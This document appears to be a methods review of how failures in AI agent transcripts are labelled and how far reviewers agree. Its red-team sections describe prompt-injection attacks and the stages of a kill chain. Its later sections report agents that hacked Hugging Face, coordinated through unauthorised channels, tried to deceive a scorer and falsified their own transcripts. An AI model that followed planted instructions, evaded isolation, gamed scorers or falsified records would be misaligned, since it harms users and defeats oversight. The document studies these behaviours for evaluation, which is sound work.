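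Plack and colleagues (2007) had three raters read 308 journal entries by medical students and record the highest level of thinking in each. An entry that contained several levels therefore got one label, much as Newman used the order of the categories to choose one label when there were several errors. Agreement was not high even with this clear rule and only three levels (kappa between pairs of raters was 0.52 to 0.58), presumably because the raters still had to decide whether an entry had reached a given level.

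Agreement can depend heavily on who does the rating. In Näsström (2009), a panel of assessment experts and a panel of teachers classified the same 35 mathematics objectives twice, months apart. Kappa was 0.47 and then 0.41 among the experts, but only 0.15 and then 0.24 among the teachers. On average, an expert gave the same answer both times for 51% of the objectives, and a teacher for 25%. Raters who often change their own answers are unlikely to match someone else's, whatever scheme they use.

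In the study closest to a direct comparison in Coleman's review, raters agreed more when they used the more ordered scheme. Näsström and Henriksson (2008) had two raters classify the same chemistry material with a revised version of Bloom's taxonomy and with Porter's taxonomy, which includes an unordered list of topics. On 102 curriculum standards, kappa was 0.45 for Bloom's and 0.07 for Porter's. On 58 exam questions, the gap was much smaller, with 0.36 for Bloom's and 0.30 for Porter's. The two schemes also differ in what they classify and how finely they divide it, so the order may have had little to do with the result.

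Accident investigators have a layered scheme called the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). It starts with the unsafe act and works back through the conditions behind it, the supervision of the people involved and the influence of the organisation. It is a natural model for incident reviews because it leaves room for causes beyond the last person or agent to act. But investigators can record factors at every layer, and don't have to file an accident under the earliest one. Agreement between them therefore depends on whether they can recognise each kind of factor, and isn't evidence of whether ordering the categories helps people choose between several errors.

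### A fair comparison

An experiment on transcripts would have to separate the effect of the stages from the effect of the rule. Reviewers could be assigned at random to one of four codebooks, all with the same number of categories:

| | No rule for choosing an error | Rule for choosing an error |
|---|---|---|
| **Unordered categories** | Choose the error that seems most important | Choose the earliest consequential error |
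| **Ordered stages** | Choose the stage that seems most important | Choose the earliest stage with a consequential error |

If having a rule raised agreement by the same amount with and without stages, the gain would come from the rule, and a team could keep whatever categories it already used. If agreement rose more with the stages, their order would be contributing to the gain. Every group would need the same amount of practice, the same information about the outcome, and no drafts. Reviewers should also record the step they had in mind, so that the researchers could tell whether they disagreed about which error counts or about what to call it.

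Such an experiment would need far more transcripts than the ten that MAST's 0.88 is based on. Distinguishing 70% agreement from 80% with reasonable confidence takes about 290 transcripts per codebook, by the usual formula for two independent samples. Giving every group the same transcripts would probably reduce that number, because differences in transcript difficulty would then affect all groups alike.

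## Language models as reviewers

Reading transcripts takes people a long time. The transcripts Cemri and colleagues studied to build MAST averaged more than 15,000 lines. Many teams therefore use a language model as a rater. This sharply lowers the cost per transcript, but the team then needs to know how often the model is right.

### Setting up a model as a rater

The prompt contains roughly what a human rater would receive: the transcript, the codebook, and instructions on what to label and how to format the answer. Some teams add a few examples that people have already labelled.

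The model can read the whole transcript in one pass or go through it step by step. In the second method, it reads the run up to a certain step and decides whether that step contains the error. If not, it moves on to the next step. This focuses the model on one decision at a time, but a 50-step run can require 50 requests. The model also has no access to later steps, where the agent may repair a mistake.

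A team can also give the model tools. The model then works as an agent itself, searching the transcript, opening particular records or images and revising its diagnosis before it answers.

### Early results

In the Who&When benchmark's original 2025 results, language models identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Part of the gap arises because a run has far fewer agents than steps to choose from. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) cites step accuracies of 25.5% and 8.8% for the benchmark's two groups of runs.

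Cemri and colleagues obtained better results the same year on an easier task. They gave OpenAI's o1 model a transcript and the MAST definitions, and asked it which of the 14 failure modes were present. The model didn't have to identify where a failure began or which one mattered most. The table compares the model's labels with those of human experts.

| | Without labelled examples | With labelled examples |
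|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 89% | 94% |
| Failure modes marked by people that the model also marked | 62% | 77% |
| Failure modes marked by the model that people also marked | 68% | 83% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.77 |

The raw agreement is less impressive than it looks. Judging from the other figures, a given failure mode was present in only about 16% of the decisions, so a rater who always answered "absent" would have agreed with the experts about 84% of the time. The labelled examples cut the share of failures that the model missed from 38% to 23%. With them, kappa came close to the 0.79 that people reached with each other on unfamiliar systems. However, the test transcripts came from the team's own agreement studies, which covered only 21 transcripts in total, and the model went on to label more than 1,600.

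### Good evidence for the wrong diagnosis

In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested five newer models on the 270 failed runs in Fine-MFA. Each model had to locate the source error, name its stage and mechanism, and cite evidence. It either received the whole transcript in a single request or used tools in one of two harnesses. The table shows scores out of 100 for the single request and for the Codex-based harness, which gave the best overall result.

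| Model | Locating the error (single request / tools) | Classifying it (single request / tools) | Citing evidence (single request / tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36 / 39 | 31 / 36 | 61 / 76 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 / 36 | 19 / 32 | 39 / 74 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21 / 41 | 14 / 31 | 27 / 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 / 36 | 19 / 26 | 32 / 56 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 / 33 | 14 / 24 | 8 / 41 |

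GPT-5.6 Sol with tools had the best overall score. It scored higher than it did with a single request mostly because it answered more often, and an empty response scores zero. On the transcripts it answered both with tools and in a single request, tools made almost no difference to its overall score. Kimi's diagnoses, however, improved considerably with tools.

These scores are not percentages of correct answers. The model gives a range of steps, and the score for locating the error is

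100 × max(IoU, 2^−(d+1) × w)

IoU is the number of steps in both the model's range and the annotators' range, divided by the number in at least one of them. The distance *d* is the average of the gap between the ranges' starting points and the gap between their end points, and *w* is the length of the shorter range divided by that of the longer. If the annotators chose step 10, a model scores 100 for step 10, 25 for step 11, and 50 for the range from 10 to 11. Because near misses also receive points, GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact range in at most 39% of the runs.

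A model's classification scores 100 if both the stage and the mechanism are right, 50 if only the mechanism is right, and 25 if only the stage is right. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the right stage in 53% of runs, the right mechanism in 33%, and both in 23%.

The evidence score is the harmonic mean of citation quality and coverage, so it is low if either is low. Quality depends on whether the cited records exist, whether the model describes them faithfully, and whether they support the model's diagnosis. Coverage is the share of the facts behind the annotators' diagnosis that the citations establish. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 76, which requires average coverage of at least 61% even with flawless citations. It therefore usually found most of the relevant facts, but still often named the wrong step or mechanism.

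The same thing happened when the models explained how an error had spread through the run. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85 for how well the transcript supported its links between events, but only 15 for matching the annotators' events and 3 for matching their links.

GPT-5.6 Sol also judged whether the evidence supported each claim, so it could have favoured its own answers. The judging software hid which model wrote each answer, and Qwen scored almost as highly for evidence, so this bias probably doesn't explain the main result. A more serious gap is that Zhao and colleagues don't report how closely their two annotators agreed before discussing each run, so we don't know what a second expert would have scored on the same scale.

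A reviewer who only checks a model's citations could easily accept a wrong diagnosis. In the cancelled order, a model might attribute the failure to step 4, where the agent cancelled order B without checking the shop's date format. It could accurately quote the cancellation and the "12 March" in the confirmation, but both quotations fit a misreading at step 3 just as well. The reviewer also needs to check that the steps before the named one were sound, preferably before seeing the model's answer, which could bias their judgment.

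A model may label the stage correctly while making little use of the evidence. In runs where annotators had needed an image to establish some fact, Zhao and colleagues hid the images the annotators had cited. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on the stage hardly changed (53.1% to 52.4%), though its accuracy on the mechanism fell from 36.6% to 29.7%. In runs where text was sufficient, removing every image raised its accuracy on the stage from 52.8% to 63.2%. Most source errors in this collection belong to the reasoning and action stages, so a model could do fairly well by favouring those two stages.

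### Rules that ignore the transcript

In October 2026, Naagarajan and Streif similarly objected that a method can score well on step accuracy without using the transcript's content if the labelled errors cluster at certain positions. They studied agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers. In most of the failures, the agent gave up and handed over to a human although the task was still possible. No single action caused these failures, so the convention was to label the step where the agent gave up, which is usually the last. Always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, depending on the data.

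They also replayed the runs to look for an action that had made the customer's goal impossible to achieve. Only 66 of 596 failures contained such an action, and the last-step rule did little better than chance on those 66. The rule's high scores therefore came from the labelling convention.

Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting a model's gain over the best such rule:

1. Calculate how often the labelled step is the first, the middle or the last, and how often a random guess would be right.
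2. Choose the best of the three position rules on a random half of the runs and measure its accuracy on the other half. Repeat this over many splits, so that the rule gets no credit for fitting the data that selected it.
3. Subtract the rule's accuracy from the model's, and report a confidence interval and a significance test.
4. Adjust the test for the number of methods compared.

A model can be less accurate than another but have a larger gain over the best rule. For example, a model that is right on 30% of runs where the best rule is right on 10% has a gain of 20 percentage points, while a model that is right on 80% of runs where the best rule is right on 85% has a loss of 5. In the data from Naagarajan and Streif, none of the methods they tested had any gain on failures where the agent gave up. Several published systems still had a clear gain on other data.

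*ReCast* gives enough detail to make this correction roughly. It compares language models with two simple rules, naming the first step and naming a random step. The table shows how far GPT-5.6 Luna beat the better rule.

| Collection of failed runs | Accuracy of the better rule | Gain, one pass | Gain, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams | 16% | +11 points | +16 points |
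| Who&When, hand-designed team | 6% | +13 | +13 |
| TraceElephant, automatically assembled teams | 13% | +2 | +17 |
| TraceElephant, hand-designed team | 7% | +1 | +9 |
| AFTraj-2K | 11% | +8 | +43 |
| Who&When Pro | 26% | +8 | +38 |

Reading the transcripts clearly helps the model locate errors, especially when it reads step by step. But these gains are upper limits, because guessing the middle or last step might have been a stronger baseline. The gains are also largest on Who&When Pro, where researchers inserted all the errors into successful runs, and AFTraj-2K, where they inserted some of them. An inserted error may stand out from the surrounding text more than an agent's own mistake does.

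Stage labels need a similar baseline. A rater who assigned every GitHub failure in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* to its largest stage, "iterative execution and refinement", would be 77% accurate. The rater's kappa would be 0, as it is for any constant answer when the other rater's answers vary.

### When several answers are reasonable

In and colleagues argue that benchmarks that accept only one answer per question make models look worse than they are. If experts reasonably disagree about which step is responsible for a failure and the benchmark records only one expert's choice, a model that picks the step another expert chose gets no credit.

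To test language models on the MP-Bench logs, In and colleagues asked six of them to mark the errors, running each model three times. They ranked the steps by how many of the runs had marked them and compared this ranking with the experts'. Their main measure, nDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most credit for ranking highly the steps that all the experts flagged. On the hand-designed team's logs, the models scored 0.29 to 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. On the automatically assembled teams' much shorter logs, they scored 0.39 to 0.79, compared with 0.31 for a random ranking. The researchers conclude that the poor results on Who&When came from assuming a single answer, not from any lack of ability in the models.

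The argument about unfair marking is sound, but the experiment can't show how much the unfairness matters. Its measure, transcripts and models all differ from those in the original Who&When results. A direct test would score the same diagnoses twice, once against a single expert's label and once against the ranking.

Ambiguity also can't explain every low score. In Who&When Pro, the researchers know where they inserted the error, and they kept only the runs in which it turned success into failure. When the three models in the *ReCast* comparison read the transcript in one pass, they still found the right step in only 21% to 33% of these runs, while a random guess was right in 26%. When they read it step by step, they reached 60% to 64%. The models could evidently recognise most of the errors, as In and colleagues would expect, but reading in one pass held them back.

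### Favourite categories

Models can also overuse a category that fits almost anything. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite correct solutions to word problems so that each contained one of nine types of error, then asked several models to name the type.

On one of the two problem sets, GPT-3.5 assigned 3,359 labels under various prompts. It assigned "calculation error" 890 times, correctly in 119 cases (13%), and "missing step" only 10 times, although 348 cases called for it. Overall, 36% of its labels were correct, and kappa was about 0.28. A wrong solution nearly always contains a wrong number, so "calculation error" often looks plausible. Detecting a missing step, like detecting a check that an agent skipped, requires working out what should have been there.

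The order of the list also mattered. "Hallucination" came last in the standard prompt, and models recognised it much more often when Li and colleagues reversed the list. On the same problem set, the reversal raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 21% to 28% and GPT-4's from 52% to 54%. Order effects are a particular risk for staged schemes because their categories have a natural order, and a team will probably print them the same way every time. The team can test for the effect by reversing the printed list while keeping the rule about which stage takes priority.

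GPT-3.5 is now very old, but extreme versions of the problem still occur. Naagarajan and Streif prompted a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters to judge whether each customer-service run had failed, and it labelled 99% of them as failures. The model also gave each run a probability of failure, but in a random pair of one failed and one successful run, the failed run got the higher probability only 43% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Success depended on the final state of the database, and a successful run could end with the same polite handover as a failed one.

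Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems*, attribute inconsistent labels to broad, predefined categories. They had a model describe each error in its own words, then used software to group similar descriptions into 39 categories. This avoids forcing errors into categories that fit poorly, but the categories have no order, so anyone who wanted stages would still have to assign each category to one.

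### When models agree

Two models that label every run a failure agree perfectly, but their agreement doesn't show that they can tell failures from successes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes the opposite case, two automated graders that pass everything. Their raw agreement is 100%, and kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

Milder shared biases are harder to spot. Suppose three models each answer a yes/no question correctly on 70% of transcripts, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them agree on 58% of the transcripts, and a majority vote is right on 78%. Now suppose that on half the transcripts, some feature of the text leads all three to the same answer, which is still right 70% of the time. Each model is as accurate as before, and agreement between any two rises to 79%, but the majority vote is right on only 74%.

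Results from In and colleagues suggest that a model tends to give similar diagnoses when it is rerun. Three runs of one model disagreed with each other much less than different models did. On the hand-designed team's logs, combining one run each from GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 for three runs of the best single model. Rerunning a model is therefore a weak check on its diagnosis. Using a different model is better, although models trained on similar text could still make the same mistakes.

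High agreement between a model and a person can be misleading too. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, kappa for the type of failure on GitHub records was 0.81 between the main annotator and a DeepSeek model, but 0.65 between the main annotator and a second person. The higher kappa doesn't show that the model was the better rater, because a language model had helped to propose candidate labels during the main annotation, which could have drawn the main annotator towards the model's answers. The second person worked without seeing any earlier labels. The samples also differed. The paper sensibly treats the model's figures as secondary evidence.

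Researchers now use agreement between models to label training data for other systems. For *ReCast*'s training data, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each read 1,496 failed runs in one pass and named the step responsible for the failure. The majority answer became the label for 1,112 runs, and people reviewed the other 384. *ReCast* then found the right step in 45% of the runs by Who&When's automatically assembled teams and 33% of those by its hand-designed team, better than any other method in the comparison. Human experts labelled those test runs, so the models' votes must have contained useful information.

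Using model-made labels for testing is riskier, because a system that shares the labelling models' mistakes will be marked correct when it repeats them. AFTraj-2K carries some of this risk, because several language models proposed and verified the decisive error in the runs that failed naturally, and these labels count in the test scores.

The *ReCast* team had people review only the cases where the models' votes were split. This misses the mistakes that the models share, because the models agree in those cases. A team could estimate how common shared mistakes are by having people label a random sample of the agreed cases without seeing the models' answer. If the models were wrong in 20 of 100 sampled cases, the error rate among all the agreed cases would probably be between 13% and 29%.

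## Staged labels in red-team exercises and incident reviews

A red-team transcript records both an agent trying to complete a user's task and an attacker trying to make it do something else. Each effort has its own stages, so "the stage where it failed" is ambiguous until the reviewer specifies which effort they mean. The problem in incident reviews is that reviewers often work from incomplete records written after the event.

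### Two sequences in one transcript

Suppose a red team tests the shop's agent by hiding an instruction in the delivery note for order A. The instruction is to send the customer's address to an outsider. This time the agent reads the dates correctly.

| Step | What the transcript records | The customer's task | The attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer's instruction: cancel whichever order arrives latest | The agent receives it | Not yet under way |
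| 2 | The agent opens both orders and the delivery note | It now has both dates | The planted instruction reaches the agent |
| 3 | Recorded reasoning: A arrives later, and the note is a request from the shop | It compares the dates correctly | The agent accepts the instruction |
| 4 | The agent tries to send the address; the harness blocks the message | Unaffected | The attack fails at its last stage |
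| 5 | The agent cancels A and tells the customer | Succeeds | Over |

The customer got the right result, and the attack failed at the last moment. But the agent made a serious mistake at step 3, when it took text in a delivery note as an instruction to follow. In Newman's terms, this is closest to a comprehension error. One reviewer might write "final stage" and another "comprehension", and an agreement measure would count this as a disagreement even though both read the transcript the same way.

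Labels based on the attacker's sequence can also make a weak agent look secure. An agent that misreads a planted instruction and does nothing stops the attack at the same stage as one that recognises the trick and refuses. Reviewers therefore need to record what stopped the attack as well as how far it got.

Real agents can finish their work while also doing what an attacker wants. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects 479 successful attacks on two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, in which the agent kept working on its task throughout. In one, an agent handling refunds believed a false claim that a customer had never received a refund. It paid the refund again and listed the payment in an otherwise complete report. A reviewer who checked only whether the agent had delivered the report would have passed this run.

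Liu and colleagues therefore labelled individual actions. They paired each attacked run with a run of the same task without the planted text, then judged 3,112 messages and tool calls that could have had lasting or outside effects. An action counted against the agent only if the planted text had caused it and it advanced the attack. The clean run serves as a control that helps show whether the planted text caused an action. Because the team kept only successful attacks, the collection can't show how often such attacks work.

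### The Promptware Kill Chain

In security, a "kill chain" is a description of an attack as successive stages, each of which gives defenders a chance to stop it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a seven-stage version for attacks that work through an AI model's input. "Promptware" is the paper's term for prompts that behave like malicious software. The paper applies the stages to 36 published studies and real incidents, and the last column of this table adds up its case-by-case classifications.

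| Stage | What the attacker achieves | Cases showing it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Malicious instructions reach the model | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something that its training or instructions should prevent | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The attack finds out what the compromised system can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The malicious instructions remain in place for later use | 17 |
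| Command and control | The attacker can send the system new instructions | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other systems, users or agents | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets a result, such as private data | 36 |

No case shows more than five of the seven stages. Every case reaches the last stage because the sample contains only attacks that worked, so a label for the furthest stage reached would be the same for all 36. A red team also has transcripts of failed attacks, where the furthest stage would vary more.

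Newman's first-breakdown rule works badly here because an attacker, unlike Newman's solver, can do without most of the stages. All 36 attacks succeeded, but a reviewer who filed each one under its first missing stage would put 32 under reconnaissance, 3 under privilege escalation and 1 under persistence.

Brodt and colleagues accept that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time, and they offer the chain as a tool for structured thinking, "not a rigid taxonomy". The position of some stages is also partly a convention. Reconnaissance comes first in older models of computer intrusion, because the attacker studies the target before breaking in, but it comes third in this chain, because the exploring happens through the planted instructions once they are inside.

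The paper's totals also vary. The number of cases with four or more stages is at least 15 in the introduction, at least 21 in the abstract and 22 in a summary table. The first two figures may be out of date rather than based on different judgements, but the individual classifications are a better basis for comparing a red team's results with these cases.

### The objection that attacks skip stages

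In August, McHugh (2026) argued in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* for labeling an attack's components instead of forcing the attack into a sequence. McHugh, who works for the AI security company Preamble, lists seven components, including the harmless-looking document that carries the malicious instruction, the instruction itself (the payload) and the route by which results return to the attacker.

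McHugh matches these components to the stages of the kill chain and finds a many-to-many relationship. Initial access can involve the route into the system, the document and any attempt to hide the instruction. The payload can belong to any of five stages, from reconnaissance to the final action. A reviewer therefore can't deduce the stage from the component, or vice versa.

The two schemes can also lead to different stage counts. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, exposed private data that Copilot already had permission to read. Brodt and colleagues record privilege escalation in this case. McHugh splits the term into defeating a model's refusals and misusing permissions the model already has, and puts EchoLeak mainly in the second group. A rater who counted only defeated refusals as escalation would find three stages in EchoLeak instead of four.

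The objection is convincing about the order of the stages. It is weaker against using them as a checklist, because a team deciding which defence to strengthen needs to know what the attack achieved before something stopped it. A red team needs to know the components when it wants to vary one part of an attack at a time.

There is also no evidence that reviewers agree more about components than about stages. McHugh provides rules for telling components apart and says they reduce disagreement, but reports no test of this. Some attacks have several objectives in succession, and McHugh expects analysts to differ over where one objective ends and the next begins, a difficulty reviewers also have with stages.

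### What a stage adds to a success rate

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Suppose a team makes 100 attempts on each of two agents and 10 succeed against each. Both agents have a 10% attack success rate, but counts for the earlier stages can show large differences between them.

| Point the attack reached | Agent A | Agent B |
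|---|---|---|
| The agent read the planted instruction | 100 | 100 |
| The agent accepted it | 12 | 80 |
| The agent attempted the harmful action | 11 | 75 |
| The action took effect | 10 | 10 |

Agent A ignored most of the planted instructions. Agent B accepted most of them, but the harness blocked 65 of its 75 harmful actions. If a software update disabled that block, about 75 of the attempts on agent B would succeed, compared with 11 on agent A. An engineer responsible for agent B would want to know this before the update, but couldn't learn it from the success rate alone.

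Stage counts also show how many attempts actually tested the agent. If the agent opened the page containing the planted instruction in only 50 of 100 runs, an attack success rate of 10% across all runs means that the attack worked in a fifth of the runs in which the agent opened the page.

The same attack can succeed in one run and fail in the next, so a single result is a poor basis for any of these labels. McHugh recommends recording a range for the expected success rate instead of a yes or no. The range will be wide unless the team repeats the attack many times. For example, two successes in ten runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 51%.

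For the delivery note, a useful record would have separate fields for the attack and the agent. The first would record that the attack reached its final stage and the harness stopped it, and the second that the agent's earliest consequential error was accepting the instruction at step 3. Raters could then disagree about one field without affecting agreement on the other.

### Incident records and Jaccard overlap

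A red team can rerun its test if the transcript is unclear, but incident reviewers may have no transcript. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compared nine collections of AI incidents and found that most relied on press articles, not reports from the organisations involved. Journalists can usually find out who was harmed, but they may have no way to learn what the system did beforehand.

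Bieringer and colleagues developed a reporting scheme for security incidents after interviewing twelve experts. It describes the incident and the underlying weakness separately, because one weakness can lead to several incidents and one incident can involve several weaknesses. A scheme that allowed only one cause per incident would lose this information.

When each incident can have several labels, researchers often measure agreement by Jaccard overlap, as Pitre and colleagues did for failed debates:

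J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of labels that two raters chose, and J is the share of those labels that both chose. If one rater chooses "planted instruction", "data leak" and "no human approval", and the other chooses "planted instruction", "data leak" and "outdated software", they share two of four labels, so J is 0.5. J is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they have no label in common.

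Jaccard overlap ignores labels that neither rater chose, so shared rejections of irrelevant labels don't inflate agreement. But unlike kappa, it doesn't correct for chance, and random choices overlap much more when the list is short. Two people who each pick three labels at random will have an average overlap of about 0.06 with a list of 32 labels and about 0.37 with a list of six.

Bieringer and colleagues found that different coders consistently identified similar topics, although ChatGPT was of limited use for this. The Jaccard overlap between coders was reportedly 0.65 to 0.78, on only five incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues' two annotators shared 66% of label assignments, a Jaccard overlap of 0.66. That figure pools all the labels, so records with many labels affect it more than they would affect an average of per-record overlaps.

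Other incident studies have reportedly found similar variation in how well coders agree. In a collection of 1,331 incidents involving children, coders agreed less on failure modes than on harms. Raters who assigned production outages to four root causes reached a kappa of 0.89.

These tasks differ in how much the rater has to infer. A rater can read the harm directly from a report about a chatbot that gave a child dangerous advice, but often has to guess whether the failure mode was a missing age check, a failed safety filter or a model that misunderstood the question. Outages are easier to classify because they usually leave logs, and a repair that restores the service is good evidence of the cause. Four categories also leave less room for disagreement than the 32 labels for organisations' responses.

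A processing stage such as comprehension is more like a failure mode than a harm. How well reviewers agree on harms or on an organisation's response therefore doesn't indicate how well they would agree on stages from the same reports.

### How METR labelled the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is far better documented than most incidents. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer security tasks, and did not know they were hacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done.

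METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They couldn't read all this, so OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of computing credit.

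They labelled several things:

- **Behaviour:** in twelve searches of the full set of transcripts, the model listed entries that showed a particular behaviour, such as helping another agent or deceiving a person. It explained each choice and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
- **Message type:** text-matching rules sorted messages into types such as questions, results and coordination.
- **Project:** a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assigned messages to 56 kinds of work, which the investigators grouped into a few broad projects.
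- **Motive:** the model tagged the reasons that agents gave for joining the attack.

None of these labels is a processing stage, and the investigators did not try to find a decisive error in each transcript. They report no agreement figure, but their account gives some idea of how reliable the labels were. One search put the share of agents with a clear interest in altering their own transcripts at 20% or more, while earlier searches with looser criteria put it at around 50%. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were genuine. The investigators also merged two projects, altering transcripts and deceiving the benchmark's scorer, because the model often confused them.

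GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, the model suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have detected a lie.

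### How the investigators inferred motive

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol tag the motives in the recorded reasoning of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several tags.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
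| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program that the task required it to exploit | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Agents had between three and four tags on average. The model also chose one primary motive for each agent. This was understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. But at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of those tags, so the split depends heavily on how the model ranked two motives that usually occurred together. METR says the distinction is often ambiguous, and it did not have time to check the tags in detail.

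The tags also rely on what agents wrote, which proved a poor guide to motive in the funding email case. Experiments revealed this, but investigators could not run similar ones here because OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. In July, METR had urged companies to log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators can examine motives much more thoroughly if they can still run the model.

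### What a Newman label would capture

Many agents on the message board had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of its target programs. A typical agent concluded that its task was impossible, looked for a way to deceive the scorer, and joined the attack hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

Most of these agents would pass Newman's comprehension stage. They often acknowledged that the attack was outside their instructions, and one reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this, so the agents could have received full marks for answers they had worked out two days before the attack. A reviewer could call this a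 comprehension error, but the belief was reasonable because the instructions warned that other methods would fail.

Transformation fits better, because the agents chose an unacceptable method. Reviewers would probably give that label to nearly all of the 700 attackers. They would agree closely, but the label would hardly distinguish one agent from another or explain why an agent that knew the rules went ahead.

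Newman's categories outside the sequence are more informative. The impossible tasks belong under question form. Motivation fits less well, because Newman reserved it for pupils who could have solved the problem by trying. These agents couldn't have solved theirs, and they were unwilling to stop. At least one agent declined to take part after recognising the attack as malicious, so the others could have declined too.

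Labeling each transcript separately also misses what the agents did as a group. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In such a transcript, the step that caused the agent to fail its task was a success for the group's project. As in a red-team exercise, a reviewer has to decide whose progress the label describes.

### Where the record begins

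The first-breakdown rule also depends on how much of the record survives and where it starts. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later found that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. With the fuller collection, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that produced them. They also found that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

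At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls whose recorded command or result was false. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but couldn't rule out subtler cases. Tool calls and results are normally the best evidence that an agent carried out its plan correctly. If an agent can falsify them, a reviewer needs other records, such as the logs of the system that received the command, before deciding that this stage was sound.

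OpenAI set the period for the investigation at June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. On July 4 their activity caused an outage at OpenAI. The company paused some of its tests, made changes and approved a restart on July 7. A reviewer could place the first breakdown in training, at the restart, or on July 8, when an agent set up the main message board. The transcripts support only the July 8 option, because they don't cover the earlier events, and the investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards.

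OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers a longer period than the outside assessment, but it acknowledges that the assessment informed its analysis. Any agreement between the two reports about the cause is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between reviewers who had worked separately, especially since both teams knew how the incident had ended.

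## Whether a stage diagnosis helps to fix the failure

Reviewers can agree perfectly on a label that nobody can use. If a codebook sorted failed runs by whether the transcript had an odd or even number of steps, every reviewer would give the same answers and kappa would be 1, but an engineer would still have no idea what to repair. Reviewers can also agree on a wrong label, like the two who misread the shop's dates in the same way as the agent. A team that wants to fix failures needs its labels to pass three further tests:

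- **Prediction:** the label predicts failures on tasks that nobody has reviewed yet. An agent that misreads day/month dates should also go wrong when a customer asks it to move a delivery due on 05/06.
- **Direction:** the label points to a particular repair. A misread date is a reason to spell out the months, which would do nothing for an agent that sends the wrong order number.
- **Advantage:** the repair works better than one chosen without the label, such as telling the agent to double-check everything.

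Advantage is the hardest of these to establish. Solvers often do better on a second attempt without any help, so showing an advantage requires a comparison group.

### Training pupils in transformation

In an unpublished 1979 study described by Clements, E. Chamberlain and P. Munro identified 52 children in grades 3 to 6 at a Melbourne primary school who had difficulty with transformation. They formed 26 matched pairs and randomly picked one child from each pair to receive ten hours of training, over ten weeks, in choosing a method. The trained children scored significantly higher than the others on a test of word problems. A year later, they still tended to score higher on a similar test, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

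That later result came from only 26 pairs, so it doesn't prove that the benefit had vanished. Chamberlain and Munro thought the gap had narrowed, and concluded that pupils need continual reinforcement of the strategies they learn.

Random assignment makes the study good evidence that the training helped at first. It is weaker evidence for the diagnosis, since every child had the same one. Clements mentions no alternative teaching for the other group, so ten extra hours of any mathematics might have raised scores as much. To test the diagnosis, a researcher could give the same training to pupils who mostly make process skills errors and see whether it helps them less.

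Clements found that stage labels could separate pupils with identical scores. John, the 14-year-old who guessed at the order of three fractions, and another grade 8 boy both got 22 of 36 questions right. Ten of John's 14 errors occurred at reading, comprehension or transformation. The other boy made six process skills errors and eight careless ones, so the two needed different help.

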